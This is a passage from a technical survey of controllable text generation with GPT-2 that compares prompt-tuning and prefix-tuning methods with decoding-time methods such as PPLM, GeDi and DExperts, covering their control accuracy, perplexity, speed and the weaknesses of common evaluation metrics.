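A learned prompt is a short set of vectors that the frozen base model processes as extra context before the text. Training adjusts only these vectors, whereas training the model itself on labels changes its weights, so a new set of labels can require another round of training and another stored copy of the model.

The idea comes from ordinary prompting, where the right context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, the word "Barack" makes "Obama" a far more likely next word. But a useful context can be hard to put into words. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that GPT-2 failed when given a written instruction to summarise a table. Searching for better wording is difficult because words are discrete, whereas gradients can adjust a vector a little at a time.

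### Vectors at the input or at every layer

A written prompt can supply only the embeddings (input vectors) of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, instead put a few trained vectors, which can take any values, in front of the text's embeddings. This is prompt tuning. For attribute control, training uses texts that have the attribute and minimises

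−Σ log p(x_t | P, x_{1:t−1})

where P is the set of trained vectors. The loss is the same as CTRL's, with P in place of the control code, but the gradient updates change only P. The number of trained parameters is the number of vectors times the size of an embedding. Five vectors for T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, come to 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters.

Li and Liang's prefix-tuning uses the same loss but trains keys and values at every layer. PPLM shifts these vectors in the model's cache for each new token, while prefix-tuning learns a few extra cache entries once and puts them before the text. The number of parameters is

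prefix length × 2 × number of layers × vector size

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A prefix of length 10 for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 has 10 × 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 491,520 parameters, or about 0.14% of the model.

The extra layers helped GPT-2. Li and Liang trained it to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, and used the BLEU score to measure overlap with human-written sentences. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7, compared with 62.2 for ten vectors at the input only and 68.2 for training the whole model. Larger models seem to need less help. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full training at 11 billion parameters, where even a single vector worked well. However, they tested language understanding, with labels or short phrases as answers, so their results are weak evidence about the fluency of longer text.

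Learned prompts are hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to each trained vector, they found sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence of vectors did not form an intelligible instruction.

### Why generation stays fast

The vectors don't change after training, so the model can keep their keys and values in its cache for the whole text. Each new token then takes one ordinary forward pass, with attention to perhaps ten extra positions and no second model or gradient computation. Li and Liang found that longer prefixes barely affected speed, because graphics processors compute attention to all the prefix positions in parallel.

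Learned prefixes add between nothing and about a quarter to generation time in published measurements. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.3 seconds per sample for both GPT-2 and prefix-tuned GPT-2. *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.643 seconds with a prefix and 0.507 without, and generation with the prefix is still much faster than PPLM. One copy of the model can also serve requests for different attributes in the same batch, each with its own prefix.

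### Teaching a prefix what to avoid

The loss above raises the probability of texts that have the attribute but doesn't directly lower the probability of texts that have the opposite attribute. A positive and a negative prefix trained separately on film reviews could both use much of their capacity to learn the general style of film reviews.

Qian and colleagues therefore trained all the prefixes for an attribute together and added a discriminative loss:

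L = 0.8 · L_LM + 0.2 · L_d, where L_d = −log [p(x|y) / Σ p(x|y′)]

L_LM is the usual language-model loss. In L_d, p(x|y) is the probability of a training text under the prefix for its own label, and the sum covers the text's probabilities under every prefix, including that one.

Suppose the positive prefix makes a positive review twice as likely as the negative prefix does. The fraction is then 2/3, and L_d is 0.41. If the negative prefix changes so that the ratio becomes nine to one, the fraction rises to 0.9 and L_d falls to 0.11. The language-model loss on this review stays the same because it depends only on the positive prefix. Minimizing L_d therefore also trains the negative prefix to make positive text less likely. GeDi computes the same fraction as a class probability during generation, but here it is computed before generation starts.

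The table shows the effect on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Percentages are the share of texts with the attribute, and numbers in brackets are perplexities.

| Attribute | GPT-2 | Language-model loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8% (13.6) | 65.1% (14.1) | 79.9% (14.3) |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2% (13.6) | 75.5% (13.7) | 83.3% (14.0) |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 57.4% (37.2) | 51.7% (78.7) | 21.7% (85.3) |
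| One of 4 news topics | 25.0% (14.1) | 85.5% (24.3) | 91.6% (22.7) |
| One of 14 encyclopedia topics | 7.2% (14.1) | 56.5% (25.2) | 90.3% (35.4) |

The discriminative loss mattered most for toxicity. A prefix trained only to imitate non-toxic comments barely reduced toxicity. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the need to avoid certain words in certain contexts, which imitation alone doesn't teach. The loss also helped greatly with the 14 topics, where each prefix has to capture what distinguishes its topic from many others.

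The extra control had little effect on the fluency of sentiment-controlled text. In the toxicity test, perplexity had already doubled without it, so most of the loss of fluency had another cause, perhaps the style of the online comments used for training. But with the 14 topics, the extra control came with a clear rise in perplexity.

Qian and colleagues also tried training without labels, using an encoder to sort the texts into two groups. This cut toxicity to 17.6%, although perplexity reached 100. The method failed for negative sentiment, scoring 40.7%, below uncontrolled GPT-2. The encoder may have divided the reviews by something other than sentiment.

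### Picking up the genre of the training text

A prompt trained on film reviews can steer the model towards writing about films. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) trained ordinary prompts for GPT-2 Large on film reviews and tested them on openings from general web text. One opening began "Doctors there treat underserved Medicaid patients", and the model continued with "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film". At least one of ten film words, such as "movie" or "director", appeared in 69.6% of the texts generated with the positive prompt and 56.6% of those generated with the negative prompt.

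DisCup avoids this by using a discriminator during training. It still takes its contexts from film reviews, but it ignores their labels and does not teach the prompt to predict their next words. For a context such as "The music sounds", training works as follows:

1. The frozen base model lists its most likely next tokens, 70 of them for positive sentiment.
2. The discriminator scores each candidate in context. In the paper's illustration, "great" scores 0.97, "funny" 0.92, "that" 0.50 and "boring" 0.05.
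3. A softmax turns these scores into weights s(c) for the tokens to encourage. The same calculation on one minus each score gives weights s′(c) for the tokens to discourage.
4. Gradient updates change the prompt to reduce the loss

−Σ s(c) log p(c | P, x_{1:t−1}) − Σ s′(c) log(1 − p(c | P, x_{1:t−1}))

The first sum raises the probability of tokens that suit the attribute, and the second, called the unlikelihood term, lowers that of tokens that don't. Generation then needs only the trained prompt, so producing 20 tokens took 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.78 for plain GPT-2 Large.

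The table gives results for neutral openings, except that perplexity and film words also cover openings with the opposite sentiment.

| Prompt | Positive | Perplexity | Film words | Negative | Perplexity | Film words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 78.1% | 38.2 | 69.6% | 73.2% | 39.6 | 56.6% |
| DisCup without unlikelihood | 91.6% | 44.2 | 3.9% | 90.6% | 36.7 | 3.5% |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 48.7 | 3.2% | 93.6% | 45.6 | 3.0% |

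Most of the improvement came from changing the training targets. Even without the unlikelihood term, the film words almost disappeared, because the targets were the base model's own suggested continuations. The unlikelihood term helped most with difficult openings, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 65.0% when the opening was negative and the continuation was meant to be positive.

Five human raters scored DisCup higher than ordinary prompt tuning for fluency (6.9 against 6.4 out of 10), even though ordinary prompt tuning had better perplexity. They also scored DisCup higher for staying on topic. The test was small, with 20 texts per system, but its results fit the examples. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, and a sentence about a film can be predictable yet make no sense after a sentence about Medicaid.

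DisCup also trades fluency for control, as considering more candidate tokens improved control but raised perplexity. This may be because the weights depend on the discriminator's scores but not the base model's probabilities, so the 70th most likely token can count as much as the first. The weights also exaggerate small differences in those scores. At the setting for positive sentiment, "great" gets about 22,000 times the weight of "funny". Only the limit on the number of candidates protects fluency in the targets, and a weak base model would supply poor candidates.

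Ma and colleagues took a different approach to the genre problem. They trained a general prefix on all the film reviews, positive and negative, and subtracted its influence during generation:

softmax(α z_specific − (α − 1) z_general)

Here z_specific and z_general are the logits with the attribute's prefix and with the general prefix. Traits the two prefixes share, such as a tendency to mention films, partly cancel. Sentiment relevance rose from 71.9 to 80.3, and perplexity fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.5. But much of the film-review genre remained. A news-topic classifier, which tends to label film reviews as science and technology, scored the ordinary prefix's text 91 for that topic and the corrected text about 85. The method also needs two passes per token, which raised the time per sample from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

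### Combining attributes

*Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained one prompt for each attribute, such as positive sentiment or Mexican food, and joined the prompts to control several attributes at once. Training a prompt for each combination is also possible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The experiments used restaurant reviews with two sentiments and three cuisines. Each prompt had 128 vectors, or 0.08% as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

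Placing two prompts one after the other partly worked, but made the text less grammatical. The prompt nearer the text had more influence. For negative reviews of American food, moving the sentiment prompt closer raised sentiment accuracy from 76.9% to 80.1% and lowered cuisine accuracy from 59.9% to 56.5%.

Yang and colleagues trace these problems to a mismatch between training and use. Each prompt was trained alone at the start of the sequence, but when two are combined, the second sits at unfamiliar positions and attends to the first prompt's vectors, which were absent during its training. One of the two fixes in *Tailor* blocks attention between the prompts and numbers each prompt's positions from 1, which makes their order irrelevant and requires no training.

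The other repair adds a connector, 128 more trained vectors placed after the two prompts. Each training text is labeled for only one attribute, so a classifier predicts the label for the other. Training uses both prompts but updates only the connector.

| Method | Right sentiment | Right cuisine | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 93.8% | 83.9% | 0.71 | 46.0 |
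| Two prompts joined | 87.9% | 64.5% | 0.63 | 55.0 |
| With blocking and renumbering | 87.5% | 70.1% | 0.63 | 52.8 |
| With a connector | 93.0% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 52.7 |

The connector recovered nearly all the accuracy and most of the grammar score. It also worked, though slightly less well, on a combination left out of its training.

When Qian and colleagues concatenated a sentiment prefix and a topic prefix, their order made no difference. This is because prefix-tuning in GPT-2 uses fixed keys and values for each prefix, so one prefix can't attend to another, and attention sums the cached entries regardless of their order. Concatenated prefixes gave weaker control than prefixes trained together. For negative text, training them together raised accuracy from 66.0% to 81.2% on sentiment and from 64.9% to 76.9% on topic, but perplexity rose from 18.2 to 41.3.

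Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, trained one shared prefix for the task, such as simplifying a sentence, together with a smaller prefix for each label, such as a target length. For each input, the model receives the shared prefix and the prefixes for that input's labels. Training the prefixes together avoids the mismatch in *Tailor*, but the training data must include all the labels.

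Labels helped more when they added information the model could not easily guess from the input. In sentence simplification, the labels included the length of the output relative to the input, and a standard quality score rose from 40.1 to 43.6. In news summarisation, they gave the article's section of the website, which a model can often guess from the text, and overlap with reference summaries rose only from 43.5 to 43.8. People rated the summaries about as fluent as those from a fully trained model.

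### Small datasets and the missing strength setting

Learned prompts can work with very little data, but the text is less fluent. When contrastive prefixes were trained on 24 examples for each of the four news topics, 81.5% of the texts were on topic, but perplexity was 56.26. Perplexity fell to 24.28 with 1,000 examples per topic and 22.69 with all the data, compared with 14.06 for the base model. A prefix trained on only 24 examples per topic probably learns their particular wording along with the topic.

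More training data did not always improve both control and fluency. For toxicity, 24 examples gave 18.8% toxic text and a perplexity of 95, while 1,000 examples gave 31.1% toxic text and a perplexity of 69. The larger set traded some control for more fluent text.

The user also can't easily choose a different balance between control and fluency, because a finished prefix is either present or absent. Activation steering, by contrast, lets the user set the strength explicitly, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes. *LiFi* (2024) lists weak control as the drawback of prefix methods. A user who finds a prefix too weak usually has to train another.

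A longer prefix is a poor substitute for a strength setting. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, explain why by writing the output of an attention layer as

(1 − α) · (attention to the text) + α · (attention to the prefix)

where α is now the prefix's share of the attention. If every position received equal attention, a prefix of length 10 before 40 tokens of text would have a share of 20%. Lengthening it to 100 would raise that to 71% and leave the model much less influenced by the text it is supposed to continue. A short prefix has the opposite problem, because its share shrinks as the text grows. Trained keys can attract more or less than an equal share, but the two shares must still add up to 1.

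Overfitting also limits prompt length. When Li and Liang used GPT-2 to turn tables into text, prefixes longer than 10 fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new data. Zhang and Song likewise found that about ten vectors were enough for DisCup and that much longer prompts worked worse.

Wang and colleagues argue that this competition for attention is why prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models, where most developers now prefer LoRA. Their evidence comes from tasks such as classification and mathematics, so prefixes may still control sentiment in a current model, but it is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 results carry over. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a prefix may suppress the model's own activations and make it less useful, but it did not test prefix-tuning.

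Some targets may also be out of reach for any prefix. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used a network trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A trained prefix improved its predictions when there were only two kinds of coin, but could not make them optimal. Changing the network's weights is more flexible.

The user can adjust α in Ma and colleagues' formula after training. Raising it subtracts the general prefix more strongly, and they note that its value has to balance control against fluency. Because α changes the next-token probabilities, the adjustable strength comes from adding decoding-time control to a learned prompt.

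## The two families compared on GPT-2

Between 2019 and 2023, several papers ran methods from both families on GPT-2. Decoding-time methods usually produced the requested attribute more often, while prompt-based methods usually kept perplexity closer to the base model's. The gap was widest in Qian and colleagues' test of negative sentiment, where GeDi reached 96.7% accuracy at a perplexity of 151 and contrastive prefixes reached 79.9% at a perplexity of 14. There are exceptions on both sides, and a method's apparent fluency can differ sharply between papers.

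### PPLM against CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM, running on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, with CTRL, a model almost five times as large. Both systems received the same opening words, such as "The chicken", but CTRL's input began with a control code, such as "Politics" or a review rating. Raters compared texts in pairs and scored fluency from 1 to 5, as in the PPLM ablation described earlier.

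| Test | System | Has the attribute (raters) | Fluency (raters) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 24.5 |
| Topic | PPLM | 56.0% | 3.61 | 44.0 |
| Sentiment | CTRL | 76.7% | 3.54 | 37.4 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 70.0% | 3.36 | 46.6 |

Neither system clearly won on control. CTRL led on sentiment by only two texts, 23 out of 30 against 21 out of 30. The counts are small because CTRL samples almost greedily, so it generated only one text per opening. Its 50% on topics is an average of very uneven results, from 100% for religion to 25% for law.

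CTRL had much lower perplexity than PPLM on topic control, but raters scored the two almost equally for fluency. Much of the perplexity gap probably comes from sampling, since CTRL nearly always took the most likely token and PPLM sampled from the ten most likely.

PPLM had its own advantage because it generated several texts and kept the best, while CTRL generated only one. In the ablation, PPLM's sentiment accuracy was 73.7% with this selection and 39.6% without it. Without selection, PPLM would probably have scored far below CTRL.

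### Control codes on ordinary web text

CTRL did worse when Liu and colleagues used prompts from web pages, such as "Trust in automation can only evolve from". PPLM, GeDi and DExperts all steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Each system wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, but PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only a tenth of the prompts. The accuracies below are for neutral prompts. The perplexities, computed with GPT-2 XL, also cover prompts that lean towards the opposite of the target sentiment.

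| System | Positive when steered positive | Perplexity | Negative when steered negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 61.8% | 43.8 | 62.4% | 35.9 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 142.1 | 61.0% | 181.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 58.4 | 91.3% | 84.1 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 45.8 | 96.2% | 45.9 |

CTRL used the same review codes as in the earlier test, but half a sentence about automation, unlike "The chicken", couldn't easily begin a review. Liu and colleagues concluded that on such prompts CTRL acts like an ordinary language model, with good fluency and poor control. On prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, CTRL wrote negative text 21% of the time, compared with 60% for GeDi and 64% for DExperts.

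For positive steering, CTRL's perplexity was only two points lower than DExperts', and its accuracy was 33 points lower. The scoring model, GPT-2 XL, may be part of the reason CTRL's fluency advantage was small. GPT-2 XL was trained on the same kind of text as GPT-2 Large, while CTRL was trained on a different collection, so CTRL's usual phrasing may get a higher perplexity.

The toxicity test in the same paper included no prompt-based system. It measured how often a prompt led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. PPLM barely lowered this rate, from 52.0% for GPT-2 alone to 51.8%. GeDi cut it to 21.7% and DExperts to 12.8%. DExperts also had about half of GeDi's perplexity.

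### Plain prompts and learned prefixes

Qian and colleagues tested two less compute-intensive kinds of prompting on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. One was their contrastive prefixes, and the other was a plain written opening, such as "This is a positive review:", before the usual prompt. For sentiment, they generated 45 completions for each of PPLM's 15 short prompts and judged them with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, which none of the controllers had been trained on. They computed the perplexities, shown in brackets, with GPT-2 Large.

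| Method | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | News topic | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.8% (13.6) | 56.2% (13.6) | 25.0% (14.1) | 57.4% (37.2) |
| Plain prompt | 71.6% (15.5) | 74.4% (15.4) | 69.7% (15.4) | 62.3% (39.0) |
| Contrastive prefixes | 79.9% (14.3) | 83.3% (14.0) | 91.6% (22.7) | 21.7% (85.3) |
| PPLM | 54.0% (14.4) | 82.7% (16.1) | – | 30.0% (148.5) |
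| GeDi | 96.7% (151.5) | 96.0% (105.6) | 96.4% (119.1) | 20.5% (166.0) |

The plain prompt did surprisingly well on negative sentiment, beating PPLM by almost 18 points with no training and only slightly higher perplexity. It worked even though GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, because negative text is a likely continuation of "This is a negative review:". But starting with "This is a non-toxic comment:" made the text slightly more toxic, perhaps because people rarely introduce a polite comment that way.

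The learned prefixes had lower perplexity than the decoding-time methods in two comparisons where control was nearly equal. For positive sentiment, the prefixes and PPLM both reached about 83%, and the prefixes had slightly lower perplexity. For toxicity, the prefixes came within about a point of GeDi with roughly half its perplexity. GeDi's sentiment scores don't show which family is better, because GeDi had much more control but much worse perplexity.

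The toxicity result is also the clearest case of a prompt-based method losing fluency, at least as measured by perplexity. The prefixes raised GPT-2's perplexity from 37 to 85. Freezing the base model and sampling from it in the ordinary way therefore doesn't guarantee text that is probable under that model.

### Exceptions from both families

*Air-Decoding* reran many of these methods on PPLM's 15 sentiment openings, with 50 positive and 50 negative texts per opening. The table gives its results, including average fluency ratings from three people on a scale of 1 to 5.

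| Method | Family | Accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefixes | Prompt-based | 62.2% | 38.5 | 3.52 |
| Contrastive prefixes | Prompt-based | 75.7% | 35.3 | 3.63 |
| DisCup (GPT-2 Large) | Prompt-based | 95.2% | 39.1 | 3.47 |
| PPLM | Decoding-time | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | Decoding-time | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | Decoding-time | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
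| Air-Decoding | Decoding-time | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |
| Air-Decoding (GPT-2 Large) | Decoding-time | 96.2% | 18.6 | 4.01 |

The prefixes fit the usual pattern when compared with GeDi and DExperts. DisCup is an exception, because it uses a learned prompt but matches the accuracy of those two methods, with a perplexity of 39. Two differences in setup probably lowered its perplexity. It ran on GPT-2 Large, the only model for which its prompts had been released, while most of the other methods ran on the smaller GPT-2 Medium. It also sampled from the 20 most likely tokens instead of 200.

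Zhang and Song's own tests suggest that DisCup's result did not depend only on those settings. Both methods used GPT-2 Large as the base model. On the web prompts from the *DExperts* sentiment test, DisCup reached 95.0% positive text at a perplexity of 48.7, and DExperts reached 94.5% at 60.6. The difference in control was much larger on negative prompts, where 65.0% of DisCup's continuations were positive, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. DisCup also scored better on toxicity, at 0.064 compared with 0.086, again with lower perplexity.

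Air-Decoding, a decoding-time method, is also an exception to the pattern. It had the highest accuracy and the lowest perplexity in the comparison, helped by a reconstruction step that prevents attribute collapse. With GPT-2 Large, its perplexity was less than half of DisCup's, even though it sampled from ten times as many tokens. The two families' usual strengths reversed in the toxicity test, where DisCup had the lower toxicity (14.8% compared with 18.5% for Air-Decoding on GPT-2 Medium) and Air-Decoding had the lower perplexity (48.3 compared with 63.9).

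These exceptions suggest that a method's family matters less than how the method gets information about the attribute. Ordinary prefixes, which are trained only to imitate examples, gave weak control. DisCup learned from a discriminator's scores for the base model's own candidate tokens, which gave it the control of a decoding-time method without a second model at generation time. However, both exceptions come from papers that introduced the winning method, and developers have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors.

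### Generation time

The studies agree much better on speed. The table gives the seconds each method took per text. Hardware and text length varied, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Qian and colleagues | Zhang and Song | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.507 | 0.78 | 0.094 |
| Learned prompt | 0.643 | 0.94 | – |
| GeDi | 0.960 | 1.86 | 0.276 |
| DExperts | – | 2.54 | 0.334 |
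| PPLM | 11.212 | 37.39 | 25.39 |

Learned prompts took about a quarter longer than GPT-2 alone, GeDi took about two to three times as long, and DExperts took a little over three times as long. PPLM took 22 to 270 times as long, which is too slow for most uses and limited how thoroughly researchers could test it.

DExperts remains effective without its largest experts. With the smallest GPT-2 as both expert and anti-expert, it took 0.186 seconds, about twice as long as the base model. Its accuracy on positive steering of neutral prompts stayed at 94.6%, and perplexity fell from 45.8 to 42.1. The small experts lost more control when the prompt's sentiment was opposite to the target. They turned 32% of continuations of negative prompts positive, compared with 36% for the large experts, and 55% of continuations of positive prompts negative, compared with 64%.

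### Why the results disagree

PPLM's perplexity for negative sentiment was 14.4 in one paper and 181.8 in another. One likely cause of the difference is the step size, which sets PPLM's control strength. Qian and colleagues used the original value of 0.03. Liu and colleagues used 0.20, which they had chosen on 20 non-toxic prompts for the toxicity test and kept for sentiment because PPLM was too slow to repeat the search. The higher setting still didn't control sentiment reliably, since only 52.7% of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive.

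Sampling can matter as much as the control method. *Air-Decoding* and Qian and colleagues ran PPLM with the same step size, base model and openings, and both scored the results with GPT-2 Large. Averaged over the two sentiments, accuracy was similar, at 69.1% in *Air-Decoding* and 68.4% in Qian and colleagues' tests, but perplexity was 34.9 in the former and 15.2 in the latter. *Air-Decoding* sampled from the 200 most likely tokens, while Qian and colleagues probably sampled from far fewer, as the original PPLM tests did. Perplexity for contrastive prefixes was also higher in *Air-Decoding*, at about 35 compared with 14, although *Air-Decoding* used its own reimplementation of them.

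Air-Decoding had lower perplexity than prefixes when both methods ran under the same sampling rule. A reader who combines the tables could wrongly conclude that prefixes are more fluent, because one paper reports a perplexity of 14 for prefixes and the other reports 27 for Air-Decoding.

GeDi's results depend on the prompts too. Krause and colleagues tested sentiment with openings of at least 150 characters, while Qian and colleagues used openings that averaged 12. For topics, the openings were at least 30 characters and an average of 15, respectively. Qian and colleagues suggested this difference as one possible reason for GeDi's poor fluency. That is plausible because a two-word opening gives GeDi's small model little text to classify and the base model little context for staying on one subject, but no one tested it by changing only the length. Long openings cause trouble for other methods,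 such as PPLM, which sometimes had difficulty turning a long, positive opening negative.

GeDi's control strength for sentiment also varied between papers. It was 20 in Qian and colleagues' tests, 30 in Liu and colleagues', and 160 in Air-Decoding's, and GeDi's perplexity was highest at 160. None of these papers lowered the strength until GeDi's accuracy matched the prefixes', so we know that GeDi was much less fluent at 97% accuracy than the prefixes were at 80%, but not how fluent it would have been at 80%.

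In Air-Decoding's toxicity table, the results for PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes come from Qian and colleagues, who generated 20 tokens per text. The table's new results come from texts of 50 tokens.

Zhang and Song probably copied their accuracies for several older methods from *DExperts*, since the figures match to the second decimal place. They also swapped two values in one column. Their table lists CTRL as producing 77.24% positive text on neutral prompts, but that figure belongs to the GPT-2 trained further on positive web text. CTRL's figure was 61.81%, so the table makes its control code look much more effective than it was.

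That table uses GPT-2 Large to score perplexity instead of the original GPT-2 XL, which raised GeDi's perplexity from 58 to 124 and DExperts' from 46 to 61. GeDi's went from about a quarter higher than DExperts' to about twice as high, although the accuracies stayed the same.

### When perplexity and readers disagree

Qian and colleagues also asked people to compare the systems. For each of 100 prompts per task, three workers read a completion from every system. They chose the one with the best language and the one that best matched the attribute, and a majority vote settled each choice.

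| Method | Best language (sentiment) | Best match (sentiment) | Best language (topic) | Best match (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 22% | 34% | 54% | 34% |
| PPLM | 24% | 16% | – | – |
| GeDi | 16% | 21% | 17% | 49% |

On topics, the plain prompt had a lower perplexity than the prefixes (15.4 against 22.7), but the workers preferred the prefixes' language almost twice as often. Qian and colleagues looked at the texts and found that those from the plain prompt were more repetitive than in the sentiment test, which would lower their perplexity while making them worse.

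High perplexity can be misleading too. A scoring model assigns a lower probability to polite text than to hostile text after a hostile opening, so a polite continuation can have high perplexity even when it is fluent. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports that its method had 109% higher perplexity than DExperts, although human judges rated its fluency as comparable or better. When Liu and colleagues steered negative prompts towards positive text, raters found DExperts more fluent than uncontrolled GPT-2, even though DExperts had higher perplexity.

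Perplexity is better at detecting severe damage. In both Qian and colleagues' sentiment test and Air-Decoding's, GeDi had by far the highest perplexity and came last with human judges. One of its negative samples reads "Write something twice." followed by "Links" and a long run of exclamation marks. A gap between perplexities of 15 and 150 is therefore good evidence of a real loss of fluency, while a gap between 15 and 23 may or may not reflect one.

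An average can also hide damage to particular kinds of text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) instead used perplexity to measure how well a detoxified model predicted human-written tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The model's generated text could still look fluent if the model avoided the subjects it handled poorly.

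Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explain why small changes in perplexity offer little reassurance here. Perplexity spreads a filter's effect over all the tokens of a text, as in the earlier calculation for perfect filtering. If a badly biased filter let through only 1% of texts about female actors, nearly eliminating the subject, the perplexity of a 100-token text about them would still rise by at most 4.7%.

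### When attribute classifiers and readers disagree

Human judges sometimes reverse the ranking for control as well. In Qian and colleagues' sentiment test, the classifier gave GeDi about 96% and the prefixes about 82%, but workers chose the prefixes as the best match 34% of the time and GeDi only 21%. The rankings can differ because the classifier scores each text alone, while the workers had to choose one winner even when several texts had the right sentiment. In such cases they tended to choose the better-written text, although they had been told to ignore language quality. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.39.

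Dathathri and colleagues found a larger disagreement between the classifier and human raters. They tested a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to write positive text. A sentiment classifier labeled 77.8% of its texts positive, but in direct comparisons with PPLM, raters judged only 13.3% positive. The model's perplexity was 217, so it may have written strings of positive words that the classifier labeled positive but that made little sense to people.

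However, human-judged accuracy in a paired comparison depends on the other system in the pair. PPLM's sentiment accuracy was 61.1% when it was paired with a simple reweighting method and 84.4% when it was paired with this reinforcement-learning model, although the second figure covers only positive text.

A classifier may also favor a controller that learned from the same data. Liu and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews from the same collection as the training data for DExperts and PPLM's classifier. GeDi was trained on different film reviews. When the researchers retrained GeDi on the shared collection, its performance fell by 1 to 2 points. Shared data therefore probably doesn't explain DExperts' lead over GeDi, but it could still have given DExperts a smaller benefit. Qian and colleagues' design is safer because they used restaurant and business reviews to judge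 models trained on film reviews.

Toxicity scores can exaggerate the difference a reader would notice. In the *DExperts* test, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 52.0% of prompts, and DExperts did so for 12.8%. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, about 2.9% of individual GPT-2 texts and 0.5% of DExperts texts would be toxic. Most random pairs, with one text from each model, would contain no toxic text. This may be why human raters judged DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic.

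The scores also become less reliable as control gets stronger. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from a 1.4-billion-parameter model under several detoxification methods, including PPLM and a filter that tried up to four samples. Average human and automatic scores fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that the classifier still scored as likely toxic were false alarms. In one model trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might only make the model avoid such words.

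In the same study, the uncontrolled model produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 44% of non-toxic prompts. PPLM reduced this to 25%. The four-sample filter reduced it to 5%, using a different classifier from the one that judged the results. Raters saw no large difference in grammar, clarity or consistency between any of the methods and the uncontrolled model. A simple filter can therefore reduce toxicity more than gradient steering with little loss of fluency, at least when acceptable text is common.

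Welbl and colleagues also warn against judging texts of only 20 tokens. A short text may not contain enough context, and cutting it off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like an insult. They found that human and automatic scores tended to agree more on longer texts. Researchers still use much of the older procedure with newer models. *UniDetox* (2025) measures toxicity over 25 generations per prompt and reports perplexity and distinct-n, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the scoring model.

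## Methods that combine prompts with decoding-time control

A written prompt needs no training but has no strength setting. DExperts has a strength setting but needs two extra models. Running one model twice, with and without a prompt, gives an adjustable strength without a separate classifier. The difference between the two sets of logits is the prompt's effect on each candidate token, and the method adds a multiple of it:

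z = z_without + α(z_with − z_without)

Here α is the control strength. The formula is the same as DExperts', with the prompted model as the expert and the unprompted model as both the base model and the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities,

p̃ ∝ p_without · (p_with / p_without)^α

At strength 0 the prompt has no effect, and at strength 1 the result is ordinary prompting. Above 1, the prompt has more influence than usual. Below 0, the method steers the text away from what the prompt describes.

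In the invented example below, the prompt asks for positive text and the text so far is "The soup was".

| Next word | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength −1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "served" | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| "cold" | 0.300 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "delicious" | 0.099 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "happy" | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

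At strength 2, the method usually completes "The soup was" with "delicious", but at strength 5 it writes "happy" almost half the time. This happens because the prompt makes "happy" ten times as likely and "delicious" only four times as likely.

As in guided diffusion models, the language model acts as its own classifier, estimating how well the text fits the prompt. At a guidance strength of 1, this classifier adds no error because every token is an ordinary sample from the prompted model. Any loss of fluency beyond that of the prompted model comes from choosing a different strength.

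### PREADD

*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) used this formula mainly for negative control. The base model, OPT-6.7B, had no instruction training. Asking such a model to avoid something can backfire, so PREADD uses a prefix that describes toxic text and sets the strength to −1.

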